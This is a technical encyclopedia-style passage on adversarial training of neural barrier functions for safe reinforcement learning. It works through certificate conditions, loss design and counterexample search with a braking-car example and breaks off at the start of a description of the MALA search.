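# Adversarial training of barrier functions for safe reinforcement learning

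## What a barrier function certifies

Adversarial training of barrier functions is a method in safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that trains controllers by trial and error while trying to prevent accidents. A barrier function assigns a number to every situation the controlled system can be in. If the number is zero or more, the system should be safe now and stay safe for as long as it runs. In the adversarial version, a neural network computes the number, and a procedure called the adversary searches for situations where the number is zero or more but the system is unsafe or later becomes unsafe. The network can then learn from those situations.

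Luo and Ma (2022) point out in *Learning Barrier Certificates* that a family of safe-learning algorithms learns what is dangerous by trial and error, comparing safe runs with unsafe ones, so it has to cause accidents first. On a simple simulated pendulum, the earlier methods they tested needed at least 80 unsafe runs. Barrier functions are in demand because, combined with a model of how the system moves, they let a controller rule out an action before anyone has seen its result.

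### States, policies and points of no return

At each time step, the system is in a state s, the controller picks an action a, and the dynamics T determine the next state, s′ = T(s, a). The controller's rule for picking actions is its policy, π. Each step also gives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximize reward over time.

The designer marks some states as unsafe, such as a robot on the floor or a car inside a wall. Some states that are not yet unsafe already make an accident unavoidable, so avoiding unsafe states one step at a time is not enough. Luo and Ma call a state viable if at least one policy, started there, never reaches an unsafe state. A state that is neither unsafe nor viable is irrecoverable, meaning that every sequence of actions from it eventually reaches an unsafe state. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues,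 2023) gives the example of a fast car on a slippery road that will hit an obstacle just ahead however hard it brakes. The designer can list the unsafe states, but there is usually no list of the irrecoverable ones, which follow from the unsafe states and the dynamics together.

A simpler car has an exact answer. It is d metres from a wall and moves towards it at v metres per second. It always brakes at 2 m/s², which is also the most its brakes can do, and time advances in steps of 0.1 s. The state is the pair (d, v), and it is unsafe when d is below 0. One step takes the car to

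d′ = d − 0.1v + 0.01, v′ = v − 0.2,

where the 0.01 m is the ground that braking saves within the step. (Below 0.2 m/s the car comes to rest during the step, after v²/4 metres.) From speed v the car needs v²/4 metres to stop, which is 25 m at 10 m/s. A car at that speed only 20 m from the wall is therefore irrecoverable. It will reach the wall about 2.8 seconds later, still doing 4.5 m/s.

### The three conditions

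Call the states with h(s) ≥ 0 the certified set. For a system whose policy is fixed, h is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

- Initial states: h(s) ≥ 0 at every state in which the system can start.
- Unsafe states: h(s) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- Invariance: whenever h(s) ≥ 0, the next state s′ = T(s, π(s)) also has h(s′) ≥ 0.

Safety follows by induction. The system starts in the certified set, and if it is there at step t, invariance keeps it there at step t + 1, so it is there at every step. The certified set contains no unsafe states, so the system never reaches one. This argument holds for runs of any length, although each condition involves at most one step of the system. According to Tan and colleagues, barrier functions are useful because they replace long-horizon reasoning with this one-step check. The certified set also excludes every irrecoverable state, without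 anyone having to identify these states. If the set contained one, the same induction would show that the system stays safe from that state, but an irrecoverable state leads to an accident.

For the car, the obvious candidate is h = d. It is non-negative at any sensible starting point and negative at every unsafe state, but it fails the invariance condition because at d = 0.5 and v = 10 the next distance is −0.49. A state at which one of the conditions fails is called a violation. Violations can be much rarer than wrongly certified states. At 10 m/s, h = d wrongly certifies every distance from 0 up to 25 m, but the invariance condition fails only below 0.99 m. A car that starts 20 m away at that speed stays in certified states for 27 steps and hits the wall on the 28th.

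Now take h = d − v²/4. Substituting the next state gives

h(s′) = d − 0.1v + 0.01 − (v − 0.2)²/4 = d − v²/4 = h(s).

The value of h = d − v²/4 stays constant while the car brakes as planned. Since v²/4 is the stopping distance, h is the gap that will remain between the car and the wall once the car has stopped, and braking as planned does not change where it stops. A car that starts 30 m away at 10 m/s has h = 5 throughout and stops 5 m short of the wall. The certified set contains exactly the states from which the car stops in time, so no valid certificate can have a larger certified set.

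Smaller certified sets are easy to find. The function d − v²/2 also satisfies the conditions for a car that starts far enough away, but it certifies a car moving at 10 m/s only if there is at least 50 m of road, when 25 m would be enough. A function that is negative everywhere has an empty certified set, yet it passes the unsafe-state and invariance conditions, and only the initial-state condition rules it out.

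The exact barrier is also sensitive to the dynamics. Suppose a cruder simulation holds the speed constant within each step. The car then ends every step 0.01 m nearer the wall, h falls by 0.01 each time, and a car that began with h = 0 leaves the certified set immediately. Subtracting a further 0.1v metres from h fixes this under either version of the motion, but shortens the certified stretch of road by 1 m at 10 m/s. Such errors are common when the dynamics are learned from data. Luo and Ma handle them by assuming a calibrated model, which predicts a set of possible next states that contains the true one, and requiring h to be non-negative at every state in that set.

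A barrier certificate proves that a system is safe, but failing to find one does not prove that the system is unsafe. Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013) point out in *Barrier Certificates Revisited* that a system may be safe even if no polynomial of the chosen form separates its trajectories from the unsafe states. In the step-by-step setting, every safe system has some certificate, since one can set h to 1 on the states the system reaches and to −1 everywhere else. This function is of little use, because writing it down requires knowing which states the system reaches, and the certificate was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

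### Invariance in continuous time

Most of the theory concerns systems that move continuously. These have no next state, so the theory uses the rate of change of h, written ḣ, instead. Nagumo proved the basic result in the 1940s: the system never leaves the certified set if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 at every point of the boundary h = 0. For the braking car, ḣ = −v + (v/2)·2 = 0, which agrees with the calculation in discrete steps.

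The theorem also requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. For example, h = d³ marks the same states as safe as h = d does, but its rate of change is −3d²v, which is zero at the wall at any speed. The boundary test therefore passes even when the car is driving into the wall. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) states the gradient condition and notes that an earlier version of its main theorem omitted it.

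One can also impose a condition on the whole certified set, not just its edge. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere is safe but too strict, because h could never fall and a car could not cruise towards the wall even from a kilometre away. Ames and colleagues instead require ḣ ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This lets h fall, but the maximum rate decreases to zero as h does. With α(h) = h, a car free to choose its braking may hold 10 m/s until it is 35 m from the wall, then must start slowing down. Tan and colleagues use the discrete-time counterpart, h(s′) ≥ (1 − α)h(s), for a constant α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, it reduces to plain invariance.

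### Certificates, control barrier functions and penalties

So far, the car has always braked. Suppose instead that the driver can choose how hard to brake, or can coast. The function h = d − v²/4 is then a control barrier function, which requires only that at every certified state some allowed action keeps the system in the certified set. At 30 m and 10 m/s, coasting for one step lowers h from 5 to 4, so the car stays in the certified set. At 25 m and 10 m/s, coasting would lower h from 0 to −1, and only full braking keeps the car in the set.

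A barrier certificate applies to one policy and may not hold if that policy changes. A control barrier function depends only on the system and its actuators. It doesn't specify which action to take, so it has to be paired with a method for choosing one, often a safety filter that replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that meets the condition. Luo and Ma use certificates even though their policy changes during training, because they treat the current policy and the learned dynamics model as one closed system.

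In its older sense, from optimization, a barrier function is a penalty that grows without limit as a solution nears the edge of what is allowed, such as −log d for the constraint d > 0. Adding it to a cost function keeps the optimizer away from the edge. According to Ames and colleagues, the name "barrier certificate" comes from this usage, and some early control barrier functions also grew without limit at the boundary. But the penalty −log d doesn't account for dynamics, so it certifies nothing about the future. It has the same value for a parked car 20 m from the wall and for a car at the same distance approaching at 10 m/s.

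### From hand-made barriers to learned ones

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, introduced the method to verify hybrid systems, in which continuous motion alternates with sudden switches, as when a digital controller changes mode. Most existing techniques computed or approximated the set of all states that the system could reach. A certificate made that computation unnecessary. Their conditions are the three above in continuous time, with the opposite sign, and must hold for every possible disturbance, a bounded input that the controller does not choose. For systems with polynomial dynamics, they searched for polynomial certificates by convex optimization. They acknowledged that, in general, it is hard to construct a certificate or to prove that a given one is valid.

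Engineers often constructed control barrier functions by hand. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) derived barriers for cruise control and lane keeping under limits on force and acceleration. Its lane-keeping barrier, for a car that must stay within 0.9 m of the lane's centre, is d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance left in the direction of drift, v is the sideways speed and a is the largest permitted sideways acceleration. With a = 2 m/s², this is d − v²/4 again. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) treats the wall, now a common example, once with velocity as the control input and once with acceleration. An object whose velocity the controller sets directly can stop at the wall, but h = d fails for the braking car because brakes affect distance only by changing speed.

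The 2016 paper left open how to compute barrier functions for general systems. The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues describes a partial solution, which is to choose an emergency manoeuvre and define h(s) as the smallest safety margin that occurs when the system carries it out from s. For the car, with full braking as the manoeuvre and distance as the margin, this gives d − v²/4. For most systems h has no closed formula, so one has to simulate the manoeuvre from each state and estimate gradients numerically, which becomes computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows.

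Neural networks made it possible to find certificates without deriving them by hand or restricting them to polynomials. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) traces the idea to 1994 work on Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities whose decrease proves that a system settles down. Practical versions arrived only in 2018 and 2019, and learned barrier functions soon followed. Luo and Ma then alternated between training the certificate against an adversary and improving the policy and the dynamics model. Another current approach, *LLM2Cert* (2026), uses language models to propose certificates and automated solvers or the proof checker Lean to verify them.

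### Every state, finitely many samples

Learning h is hard because its conditions must hold at every state in a continuous region, while training checks them at finitely many. Dawson and colleagues, for example, train a barrier for a spacecraft that must keep its distance from another, using 100,000 sampled states. The state has six coordinates, so a regular grid with that many points would have fewer than seven along each axis. They describe meeting the conditions at all the samples as only statistical evidence that the certificate is valid. The faulty barrier h = d shows how weak such evidence can be, because among states at 10 m/s and uniformly random distances between 0 and 100 m, only about one in a hundred is a violation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, likewise hold that testing alone cannot give the guarantees that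 safety-critical uses need, and treat the barrier conditions as inequalities to prove over a whole region.

Adversarial training replaces the average sample by the worst one. For a given h, consider every certified state and find the one whose next state has the lowest value of h. Then adjust the parameters of h to raise that lowest value, and repeat. Luo and Ma write this as a minimum over the barrier's parameters φ of a maximum over states:

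min over φ of [ max over s with h_φ(s) ≥ 0 of −h_φ(s′) ].

If the inner maximum is zero or less, invariance holds at every certified state. The minimization can therefore stop at any φ that brings the maximum down to zero, even if another φ would lower it further. But the maximization must find the true worst case, because if the adversary stops at a less severe state, the computed value can be below zero while a violation remains elsewhere in the certified set.

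## Turning the barrier conditions into a loss

The min-max objective above covers only the invariance condition. Setting h to 1 at every state would lower the objective to −1, below the target of zero, even though this h certifies a car inside the wall as safe. Training must therefore also impose the initial-state and unsafe-state conditions. One way is to add a penalty to the loss, the number that training minimizes, whenever a sampled state breaks a condition. The other is to choose a formula for h that satisfies the condition for any values of the network's parameters.

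Designers can build some barrier conditions into the function's formula and leave others to training. The conditions on initial and unsafe states are easy to build in because they concern one state at a time. Invariance depends on the dynamics, and the methods below all leave it to training.

### Penalties at sampled states

The usual penalty is a hinge, max(0, x), which is zero while x is negative and equals x otherwise. With a margin m > 0, the three conditions become three terms:

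- Initial states: max(0, m − h(s)), averaged over sampled initial states.
- Unsafe states: max(0, m + h(s)), averaged over sampled unsafe states.
- Invariance: max(0, m − h(s′)), averaged over sampled states with h(s) ≥ 0.

The loss is a weighted sum of these averages. With m = 0.1, an unsafe state with h = 0.3 adds 0.4 to its term, one with h = −0.05 adds 0.05, and one with h at or below −0.1 adds nothing. States that already satisfy their condition by at least the margin contribute nothing to the gradient.

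Without the margin, an unsafe state with h exactly 0 would add nothing to the loss, even though h ≥ 0 certifies it as safe. The margin also extends the result at a sample to the states around it. If h changes by at most L per unit of distance and h ≤ −m at a sample, then h is negative at every state closer to the sample than m/L. With m = 0.1 and L = 10, that distance is 0.01 units.

A margin in the invariance term can be impossible to satisfy everywhere. A parked car stays where it is, so h(s′) = h(s). Any continuous h that is negative inside the wall and positive far from it takes every value in between, including m/2, and a parked car with h = m/2 incurs a loss of m/2 without breaking any condition. The threshold for this term is therefore m, because if the hinge is at most m at every certified state, then h(s′) ≥ 0 at all of them and invariance holds.

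Zero loss on a set of samples proves that the conditions hold at those samples and, given a bound on the slope of h, close to them, but it doesn't prove that they hold in the rest of the state space. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, train barriers with three weighted hinge terms and give an example of this gap. Their systems are random, so after conversion to the sign used here, h(s) is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe from s, and h must not fall on average from one step to the next. For a two-dimensional oscillator with a small disturbance, they trained a policy and a barrier on samples, then found that the barrier violates this condition at (0.79, −0.32), where h is at least 0.873 but its expected value one step later is at most 0.867. In simulation, about 43% of runs left the safe region within 400 steps.

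Randomness also distorts the hinge. Cao and colleagues estimate the expected next value from a single simulated step, because a system in operation rarely visits the same state twice. Suppose h stays level on average but rises or falls by 0.1 with equal probability. The condition holds, but the hinge is 0.1 half of the time and averages 0.05. The training signal is therefore biased even with unlimited data, and Cao and colleagues accept that the resulting barrier may be invalid.

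Sampling more densely narrows the gaps between tested states but does not close them. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) applies the hinge to a bound on the worst value in a small box around each sample, so the loss covers regions instead of points.

### Conditions built into the form of h

Luo and Ma found it hard to enforce all three conditions at once on a neural network, so they chose a form that takes care of two:

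h(s) = 1 − Softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − B(s).

Here f is a neural network with a single output, and s₀ is the state where every run starts. Softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is a smooth version of the hinge that is positive for every x. The designer writes B by hand so that it is close to 0 at typical safe states and greater than 1 at every unsafe state. This requires only the definition of "unsafe", not knowledge of which states are irrecoverable.

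At the starting state the two values of f cancel. Softplus(0) = ln 2, so if B(s₀) = 0,

h(s₀) = 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31,

and no change to the network can alter this. At an unsafe state, 1 − B(s) is already negative and the Softplus term lowers it further, so h is negative there too. At the remaining states, the network decides. Where B = 0, h is non-negative exactly when f(s) exceeds f(s₀) by no more than ln(e − 1), or about 0.54.

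The unsafe-state guarantee is only as good as B. In an appendix to the March 2022 revision of their paper, Luo and Ma print a formula for tasks that limit an angle θ to at most θmax in either direction:

B(s) = max(0, 100(|θ|/θmax − 1)).

They state that B equals 1 at the boundary of the safe set, but the formula gives 0 at |θ| = θmax and reaches 1 only at 1.01 θmax. Between those angles the state is unsafe but 1 − B(s) is still positive, so a low enough f makes h positive too. At 1.005 θmax, B is 0.5, and the form certifies the state if f(s) is at least 0.43 below f(s₀). On the pendulum tasks, where θmax is 1.5 radians, the unprotected band is 0.015 radians wide, a little under one degree.

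The main text of the NeurIPS 2021 version of Luo and Ma's paper requires B to exceed 1 at every unsafe state but gives no formula. The formula printed elsewhere does not meet that requirement, though the form of h is sound when B meets it. Adding 1 inside the maximum would fix the formula. The result, max(0, 1 + 100(|θ|/θmax − 1)), is 0 up to 0.99 θmax, equals 1 at the limit and exceeds 1 beyond it.

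Whether the band matters in practice depends on the task. The pendulum's motor cannot hold the pole at more than about 0.41 radians from vertical, so a pole that swings outward past 1.5 radians keeps falling until it passes 1.515, where h is negative. This violates the invariance condition, which therefore compensates for the faulty B. Other tasks limit a cart's position to 0.9 on either side, and the same formula leaves a band from 0.9 to 0.909. A cart can roll to 0.905, stop and come back without leaving the certified set, so invariance would hold even though the cart had been in an unsafe state.

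For systems that can start in many states, Luo and Ma suggest multiplying the Softplus term, now applied to f(s) alone, by a factor that is 0 on the set of initial states and 1 elsewhere. This makes h equal to 1 − B(s) at every initial state, but h can then jump at the edge of that set. If f = 2 just outside, h drops from 1 to about −1.1 across the edge, and gradients computed on either side don't reflect the drop.

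Building a condition into the function's form does not make an unsafe policy certifiable. If the policy crashes from s₀, every function of Luo and Ma's form (with a correct B) is positive at the start of that run and negative at the crash, so the run must at some point step from a certified state to an uncertified one. With this form, every possible failure is a failure of invariance, so training has only that kind of violation to remove.

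### A form that can only shrink the allowed set

Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, build a control barrier function on a similar principle. They start from a function r(s) that the designer supplies and that is non-negative exactly at the allowed states. For the car, r = d. They then subtract a learned square:

r*(s) = r(s) − (g(s) − g(sₑ))²,

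where g is a neural network and sₑ is a state that any sensible certified set should contain, such as the system's equilibrium. A square is never negative, so r* is at most r everywhere. Training can remove states from the allowed set but can never add one. At sₑ the square vanishes, which keeps the certified set from being empty.

When actions affect r only through its rate of change, as brakes affect distance through speed, the barrier also needs a rate term, h = r* + cṙ with c > 0. For the car, this gives

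h = d − (g(s) − g(sₑ))² − cv.

If sₑ is a parked car and the network learns g = v/2, then h = d − v²/4 − cv. This is the exact barrier from the previous section minus a small allowance, cv. With c = 0.1, it is the more cautious version that also held in the cruder simulation. If the network learns nothing and g is constant, then h = d − cv. Liu and colleagues call such a function limit-blind, because it would be valid if the brakes could be arbitrarily strong.

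Luo and Ma's form has the same structure, with 1 − B(s) in place of r and the Softplus term as the amount subtracted. Liu and colleagues also mention a version that subtracts Softplus(g(s)) instead of the square. This version doesn't require the user to pick sₑ, but the certified set may be empty when training begins.

### The invariance term

Take the limit-blind barrier with c = 0.5, h = d − 0.5v, and the car that always brakes at 2 m/s². Suppose that training examines the state d = 2, v = 4. There h(s) = 2 − 2 = 0, so the state is just inside the certified set. One step later,

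d′ = 2 − 0.4 + 0.01 = 1.61, v′ = 4 − 0.2 = 3.8, h(s′) = 1.61 − 1.9 = −0.29.

The hinge is 0.29 without a margin and 0.39 with m = 0.1. This violation is dangerous because the car needs 4 m to stop but has only 2 m, so it will hit the wall at about 2.8 m/s. Other violations are harmless. For example, at d = 0.75 and v = 1.5, the same barrier gives h(s′) = −0.04, but the car stops with 19 cm to spare. The loss measures how badly the certificate fails, which is only loosely related to the physical danger.

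Luo and Ma train with this plain condition but also describe the stricter one, which limits how fast h may fall. They write it as h(s′) ≥ αh(s) with 0 ≤ α < 1, so their α corresponds to 1 − α in the notation of Tan and colleagues. At d = 3 and v = 4, h falls from 1 to 0.71. This satisfies the plain condition, but the stricter one with α = 0.9 requires h(s′) to be at least 0.9, so the hinge is 0.9 − 0.71 = 0.19.

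Luo and Ma state the stricter condition for every state, certified or not. At an uncertified state, it requires h to move back towards zero. A car at rest inside the wall cannot meet this requirement. Its state no longer changes, so h(s′) equals h(s), which is less than αh(s) because h(s) is negative. A loss that includes such states can never reach zero, so it makes sense to restrict the term to certified states.

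**Uncertain dynamics.** With a calibrated model, the term uses the worst of the predicted next states, which Luo and Ma write as

U(s, a, h) = max over s′ in T̂(s, a) of −h(s′),

where T̂(s, a) is the predicted set. In their implementation the set consists of the predictions of five neural networks, so computing U means evaluating h five times and keeping the lowest value. For the car, suppose that the model allows any braking between 1.8 and 2 m/s². At d = 0.55 and v = 1.1, braking at 2 m/s² gives h(s′) = 0, which passes. Braking at 1.8 gives −0.011, which fails. A less certain model therefore supports a smaller certified set, and Luo and Ma expect theirs to grow as the model improves.

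For a control barrier function, the loss term uses the allowed action that gives the highest h(s′) instead of the policy's action. At d = 2.35 and v = 4, coasting gives h(s′) = −0.05 and full braking gives 0.06, so the condition holds. At d = 2 and the same v, even full braking gives −0.29, so no allowed action satisfies the condition.

Finding the best action could require a separate optimization at every state. Liu and colleagues avoid this for control-affine systems, in which the action enters the equations of motion linearly: ṡ = F(s) + G(s)a. The rate of change of h is then

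ḣ = ∇h(s)·F(s) + (∇h(s)·G(s))a,

which is also linear in a. Their actions lie in a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. A linear function on such a region reaches its maximum at a corner, so it is enough to compute ḣ at each corner and keep the largest value. For the car, the corners are no braking and full braking. For the quadcopter in their experiments, each corner has every one of the four rotors either off or at full power, which makes 16 combinations. With h = d − 0.5v and braking b, ḣ = −v + 0.5b, so at 4 m/s the best the car can do is −3. Holding h level would take brakes of 8 m/s².

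The shortcut depends on continuous time. In discrete time, the term contains h(T(s, a)), which is generally nonlinear in a when h is a neural network, so the best action may not be at a corner.

Continuous time also lets Liu and colleagues restrict the loss term to the boundary h = 0, since a continuous path cannot leave the certified set without crossing it. A discrete step can jump over the boundary from inside the set, so violations are not confined to h = 0. At 4 m/s, the violations of h = d − 0.5v fill the strip from d = 2 to d = 2.29. When Liu and colleagues simulated their controller in discrete steps, they made it intervene whenever the next step would cross the boundary.

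### Two ways to remove a violation

Training can repair a violation of invariance by raising h at the next state, or by lowering h at the current state so that it is no longer certified. A hinge loss on a fixed sample accounts only for raising h at the next state, and this can make the barrier worse.

Suppose the car's barrier is h = d − kv, with k starting at 0.5. At the sample d = 2, v = 4, the loss is −h(s′) = 3.8k − 1.61. Gradient descent therefore lowers k, and at k = 0.42 the loss at this sample is zero. But the new barrier certifies more states. At 4 m/s it now certifies a distance of 1.68 m, where h(s′) is about −0.31, slightly worse than the original violation. Repeating the procedure with new samples lowers k further, moving the barrier towards the faulty h = d.

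The worst certified state at 4 m/s always lies on the boundary, where d = 4k, and its loss is 0.39 − 0.2k. Lowering this requires a larger k. Luo and Ma obtain the correct direction by accounting for the movement of the boundary. If s* is the worst certified state, the gradient of their objective with respect to the parameters φ is

∇φU(s*, π(s*), h) + ν∇φh(s*).

The multiplier ν is zero when s* lies strictly inside the certified set. When s* lies on the boundary, ν is the length of U's gradient with respect to the state divided by the length of h's. For the car at a fixed speed of 4 m/s, ν = 1. The two parts of the formula are then 3.8 and −4, and their sum is −0.2, the slope of 0.39 − 0.2k. The extra part lowers h at s*, which moves s* out of the certified set.

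The hinge max(0, h(s) − h(s′)), which compares the two values directly, also gives a slope of −0.2 here. Cao and colleagues use the version of this comparison for random systems. In the deterministic case, it has the drawback noted earlier that it does not allow h to fall.

### Keeping the certified set large

For the family h = d − kv, removing every violation at 4 m/s requires k = 1.95, which certifies the car at that speed only if it has 7.8 m of road, although 4 m is enough. Covering speeds up to 10 m/s requires k = 4.95, which at 10 m/s means 49.5 m of road instead of 25 m. The loss so far does not penalize these overly large distances. Shrinking the certified set tends to lower the loss, because invariance can then fail at fewer states, and in the extreme the set need contain little more than the states on a single safe run.

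A certificate that covers only a small set of states can be valid but almost useless. Luo and Ma's algorithm collects data only inside the certified set, so if the set stays small, the policy has little room to improve. In Liu and colleagues' method, the set is the region where a controller may pursue its task without interference. Both papers therefore add a term to the loss that favors larger sets.

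Luo and Ma compare the new barrier h with ĥ, the one from the previous round of training, and add

0.001 × the average over states of max(0, ĥ(s) − h(s)).

If this term is zero at every state, then h ≥ ĥ everywhere and the new certified set contains the old one. The term only penalizes drops below ĥ, so any growth has to come from elsewhere, mainly from a more accurate dynamics model. The small weight matters because the policy changes between rounds, and a state that was safe under the old policy may not be safe under the new one. An average drop of 1 in h adds only as much to the loss as a violation of 0.001, so the invariance term can still override the old barrier. Luo and Ma plot the certified set growing over 15 rounds on a cart-pole task and credit the size term for it, but the plot includes no run without the term.

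Liu and colleagues directly reward a larger certified set. With the sign convention used here, they add to the loss a weighted sum of sigmoid(−h(s)) over sampled states, where h defines the set. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), runs from 0 to 1, so the sum is a soft count of the samples outside the set. The sigmoid is steepest at h = 0, and its slope at h = −5 is less than 3% of that maximum, so the term mostly pulls in states just outside the boundary and has little effect on distant ones.

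They tested the term on a quadcopter that balances a pendulum, a system with ten state coordinates. They trained barriers with different weights, chose ones with similarly low losses, and estimated the size of each certified set from 2.5 million random states.

| Weight of the size term | Certified share of the domain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00572% |
| 10 | 0.00836% |
| 50 | 0.0134% |
| 200 | 0.0191% |

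The largest weight makes the set 3.3 times as large as it is without a size term. The shares correspond to about 143 and 478 of the sampled states, so sampling error in the volume estimate cannot explain the difference, though the table has only one barrier per weight. The percentages look tiny because volume shrinks quickly in ten dimensions. A box that spans 38% of the range of every coordinate fills about 0.006% of the domain, and a box that spans 42% fills nearly 0.02%. The gain is about 13% per coordinate.

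A loss term that rewards a larger certified set competes with the barrier conditions, and too large a weight on it would certify states that violate them. A small enough weight cannot outweigh a hinge penalty, whose slope stays constant until the violation is gone. If the hinge is squared, however, its slope falls to zero as the violation shrinks, so any weight on size leaves some violation.

Volume alone is therefore a poor measure of a barrier. On the quadcopter, Liu and colleagues compared their network with a hand-picked formula whose parameters they tuned on the same objective. The formula's certified set was about 54 times as large, but only 78.68% of sampled states on its boundary had an action that met the condition, compared with 99.00% for the network. On a toy pendulum with two state coordinates, they could compute the largest possible set, and the learned set reached 95% of that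 set's volume.

No such reference exists for the quadcopter, but Liu and colleagues found evidence that their set could have been larger. Another baseline, a controller that plans ahead under the same limits, had a safe volume only 8% as large as theirs, but its safe region was larger than the network's in one two-dimensional slice. They attribute the shortfall to the size term, which acts only at scattered points and so doesn't push some parts of the boundary outward.

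## Searching for states that break the conditions

The invariance term can only remove violations at the states where training evaluates it, so training needs a way to choose those states. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) starts from an ideal loss that contains three worst-case searches. Because these searches may be intractable for large networks, the paper replaces them with averages over sampled states and notes that minimizing these averages does not guarantee an ideal loss of zero. Adversarial training keeps the search for the worst violation of invariance but does it approximately.

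### Alternating between search and repair

The procedure alternates between two steps:

1. Hold h fixed and search the certified set for the states with the highest loss.
2. Hold those states fixed and adjust the parameters of h to lower the loss there.

The adjustment also changes h at other states, which changes the certified set, so the search has to run again. Liu and colleagues call the search the critic and the update the learner. Ideally, training ends when the search no longer finds a state with a positive loss.

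Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, explain why the search should follow the current h. The invariance condition applies only inside the certified set, which is not known until training ends. One earlier method fixed a region in advance and required the condition to hold at every sampled state in it. This makes the barrier more cautious than necessary, and for some systems no such region may exist.

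Shakhesi and colleagues use a verification algorithm to search for counterexamples. They add each one to a growing list of training samples and resume training on the whole list. Luo and Ma, as well as Liu and colleagues, instead maintain a pool of candidate states that moves as h changes. A permanent list guards against later updates that certify an old counterexample again, whereas with a moving pool, the search has to rediscover it.

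Nothing guarantees that the alternation converges. Luo and Ma say in a footnote that they do not aim for formal end-to-end guarantees, partly because the min-max problem is nonconvex.

### The gradient at the worst state

To update h, training needs to know how the worst loss depends on the parameters φ. Write U(s) for the loss at a state, which is −h(s′) when the model predicts a single next state, and C(φ) for its maximum over the certified set. Let s* be the state where U reaches this maximum. When φ changes, U changes at s*, and s* itself moves. By the chain rule,

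dC/dφ = ∇φU(s*) + (∂s*/∂φ)·∇ₛU(s*).

The envelope theorem, a standard result about optimization problems with parameters, makes it unnecessary to compute ∂s*/∂φ in the last term. This derivative describes how the result of an entire search changes with φ, so computing it would likely take a lot of computation.

If s* lies strictly inside the certified set, it is a local maximum of U, so ∇ₛU(s*) = 0 and the last term vanishes.

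On the edge of the certified set, U may still be rising at s*, with only the constraint h(s) ≥ 0 preventing the search from going further. The uphill direction must then point straight out of the set, since otherwise the search could still improve by sliding along the edge. In symbols,

∇ₛU(s*) = −ν∇ₛh(s*), with ν ≥ 0.

After a small change in φ, s* is still on the edge, so h(s*) is still zero. Its total change is therefore zero as well:

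∇φh(s*) + (∂s*/∂φ)·∇ₛh(s*) = 0.

Together, these two equations turn the last term of the chain rule into ν∇φh(s*), which gives

dC/dφ = ∇φU(s*) + ν∇φh(s*).

This is the update from the previous section. The multiplier ν measures how fast the worst loss rises as the certified set grows. If an update raises h by 0.01 around s*, the set's edge moves outward there, and this movement alone adds 0.01ν to the worst loss. Taking the norm of both sides of the equation for ∇ₛU gives the ratio that Luo and Ma use for ν.

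The derivation assumes a single, exactly known worst state. In practice, searches find only approximate worst states, and a neural network usually has several local maxima. Luo and Ma found that averaging the gradient over many such states was more efficient and reliable.

### A training run on the car

The braking car is simple enough to solve the search by hand. Take the barrier h = d − cv with c = 0.5, and consider speeds up to 5 m/s. Over one step of braking, h changes by 0.01 + 0.2c − 0.1v, so the loss is

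U(s) = −h(s′) = 0.1v − 0.01 − 0.2c − h(s).

The loss is highest at the top speed and on the edge of the certified set, where h(s) = 0. The worst state is therefore v = 5 m/s, d = 2.5 m. One step later, the car is 2.01 m from the wall and moving at 4.8 m/s, so h(s′) = 2.01 − 2.4 = −0.39.

At this state, raising c by one unit would raise U by 4.8 (the next speed) and lower h by 5 (the current speed). With ν = 1, the gradient is 4.8 − 5 = −0.2. If the learning rate, which multiplies the gradient to give the step size, is 1, every update raises c by 0.2.

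| Updates | c | Worst state (v = 5) | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | d = 2.5 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.7 | d = 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.3 | d = 6.5 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 2.3 | d = 11.5 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2.5 | d = 12.5 | −0.01 |

The barrier becomes valid at c = 2.45, which training passes on the tenth update. After the fourth update, though, it already certifies only states from which the car can stop in time, since stopping from 5 m/s takes 6.25 m. A car at d = 6.5 and v = 5 would stop 25 cm from the wall, but it would leave the certified set on the way, which the loss penalizes. The last six updates remove only violations like this one, which do not lead to a crash.

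The resulting barrier is also very cautious. At c = 2.5, the car may travel at 1 m/s only if it has 2.5 m of road, although it can stop in 0.25 m. At 5 m/s, the barrier requires 12.5 m, twice the stopping distance. The barrier is this cautious because the stopping distance v²/4 is a curve, while cv is a straight line that has to be steep enough for the highest speed. The search didn't cause the problem, since it returned the exact worst state every time. A larger weight on the size term couldn't help either, because no c below 2.45 is valid. A neural network can follow the stopping distance more closely because it can represent a curve.

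The formula for ν, which compares the lengths of two gradients, is correct only if the edge of the certified set is the only constraint limiting the search. In the car example, the speed limit of 5 m/s also limits it, so the two gradients are not quite parallel. Their lengths give ν ≈ 1.04 instead of 1, which changes the slope from −0.2 to about −0.42. The update still raises c, but by about twice as much.

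### Noisy ascent inside the certified set

No formula gives the worst state for a neural barrier, so Luo and Ma search for it with 10,000 candidate states. They move each candidate with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which samples from a probability density using gradient ascent with added noise and an acceptance test. To favor states with high loss U(s), they make the density proportional to exp(30U(s)) inside the certified set. A state whose loss is 0.1 higher is then e³, or about 20, times as likely. Outside the set, a penalty divides the density by e¹⁰⁰⁰.

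For each candidate s, the algorithm does the following:

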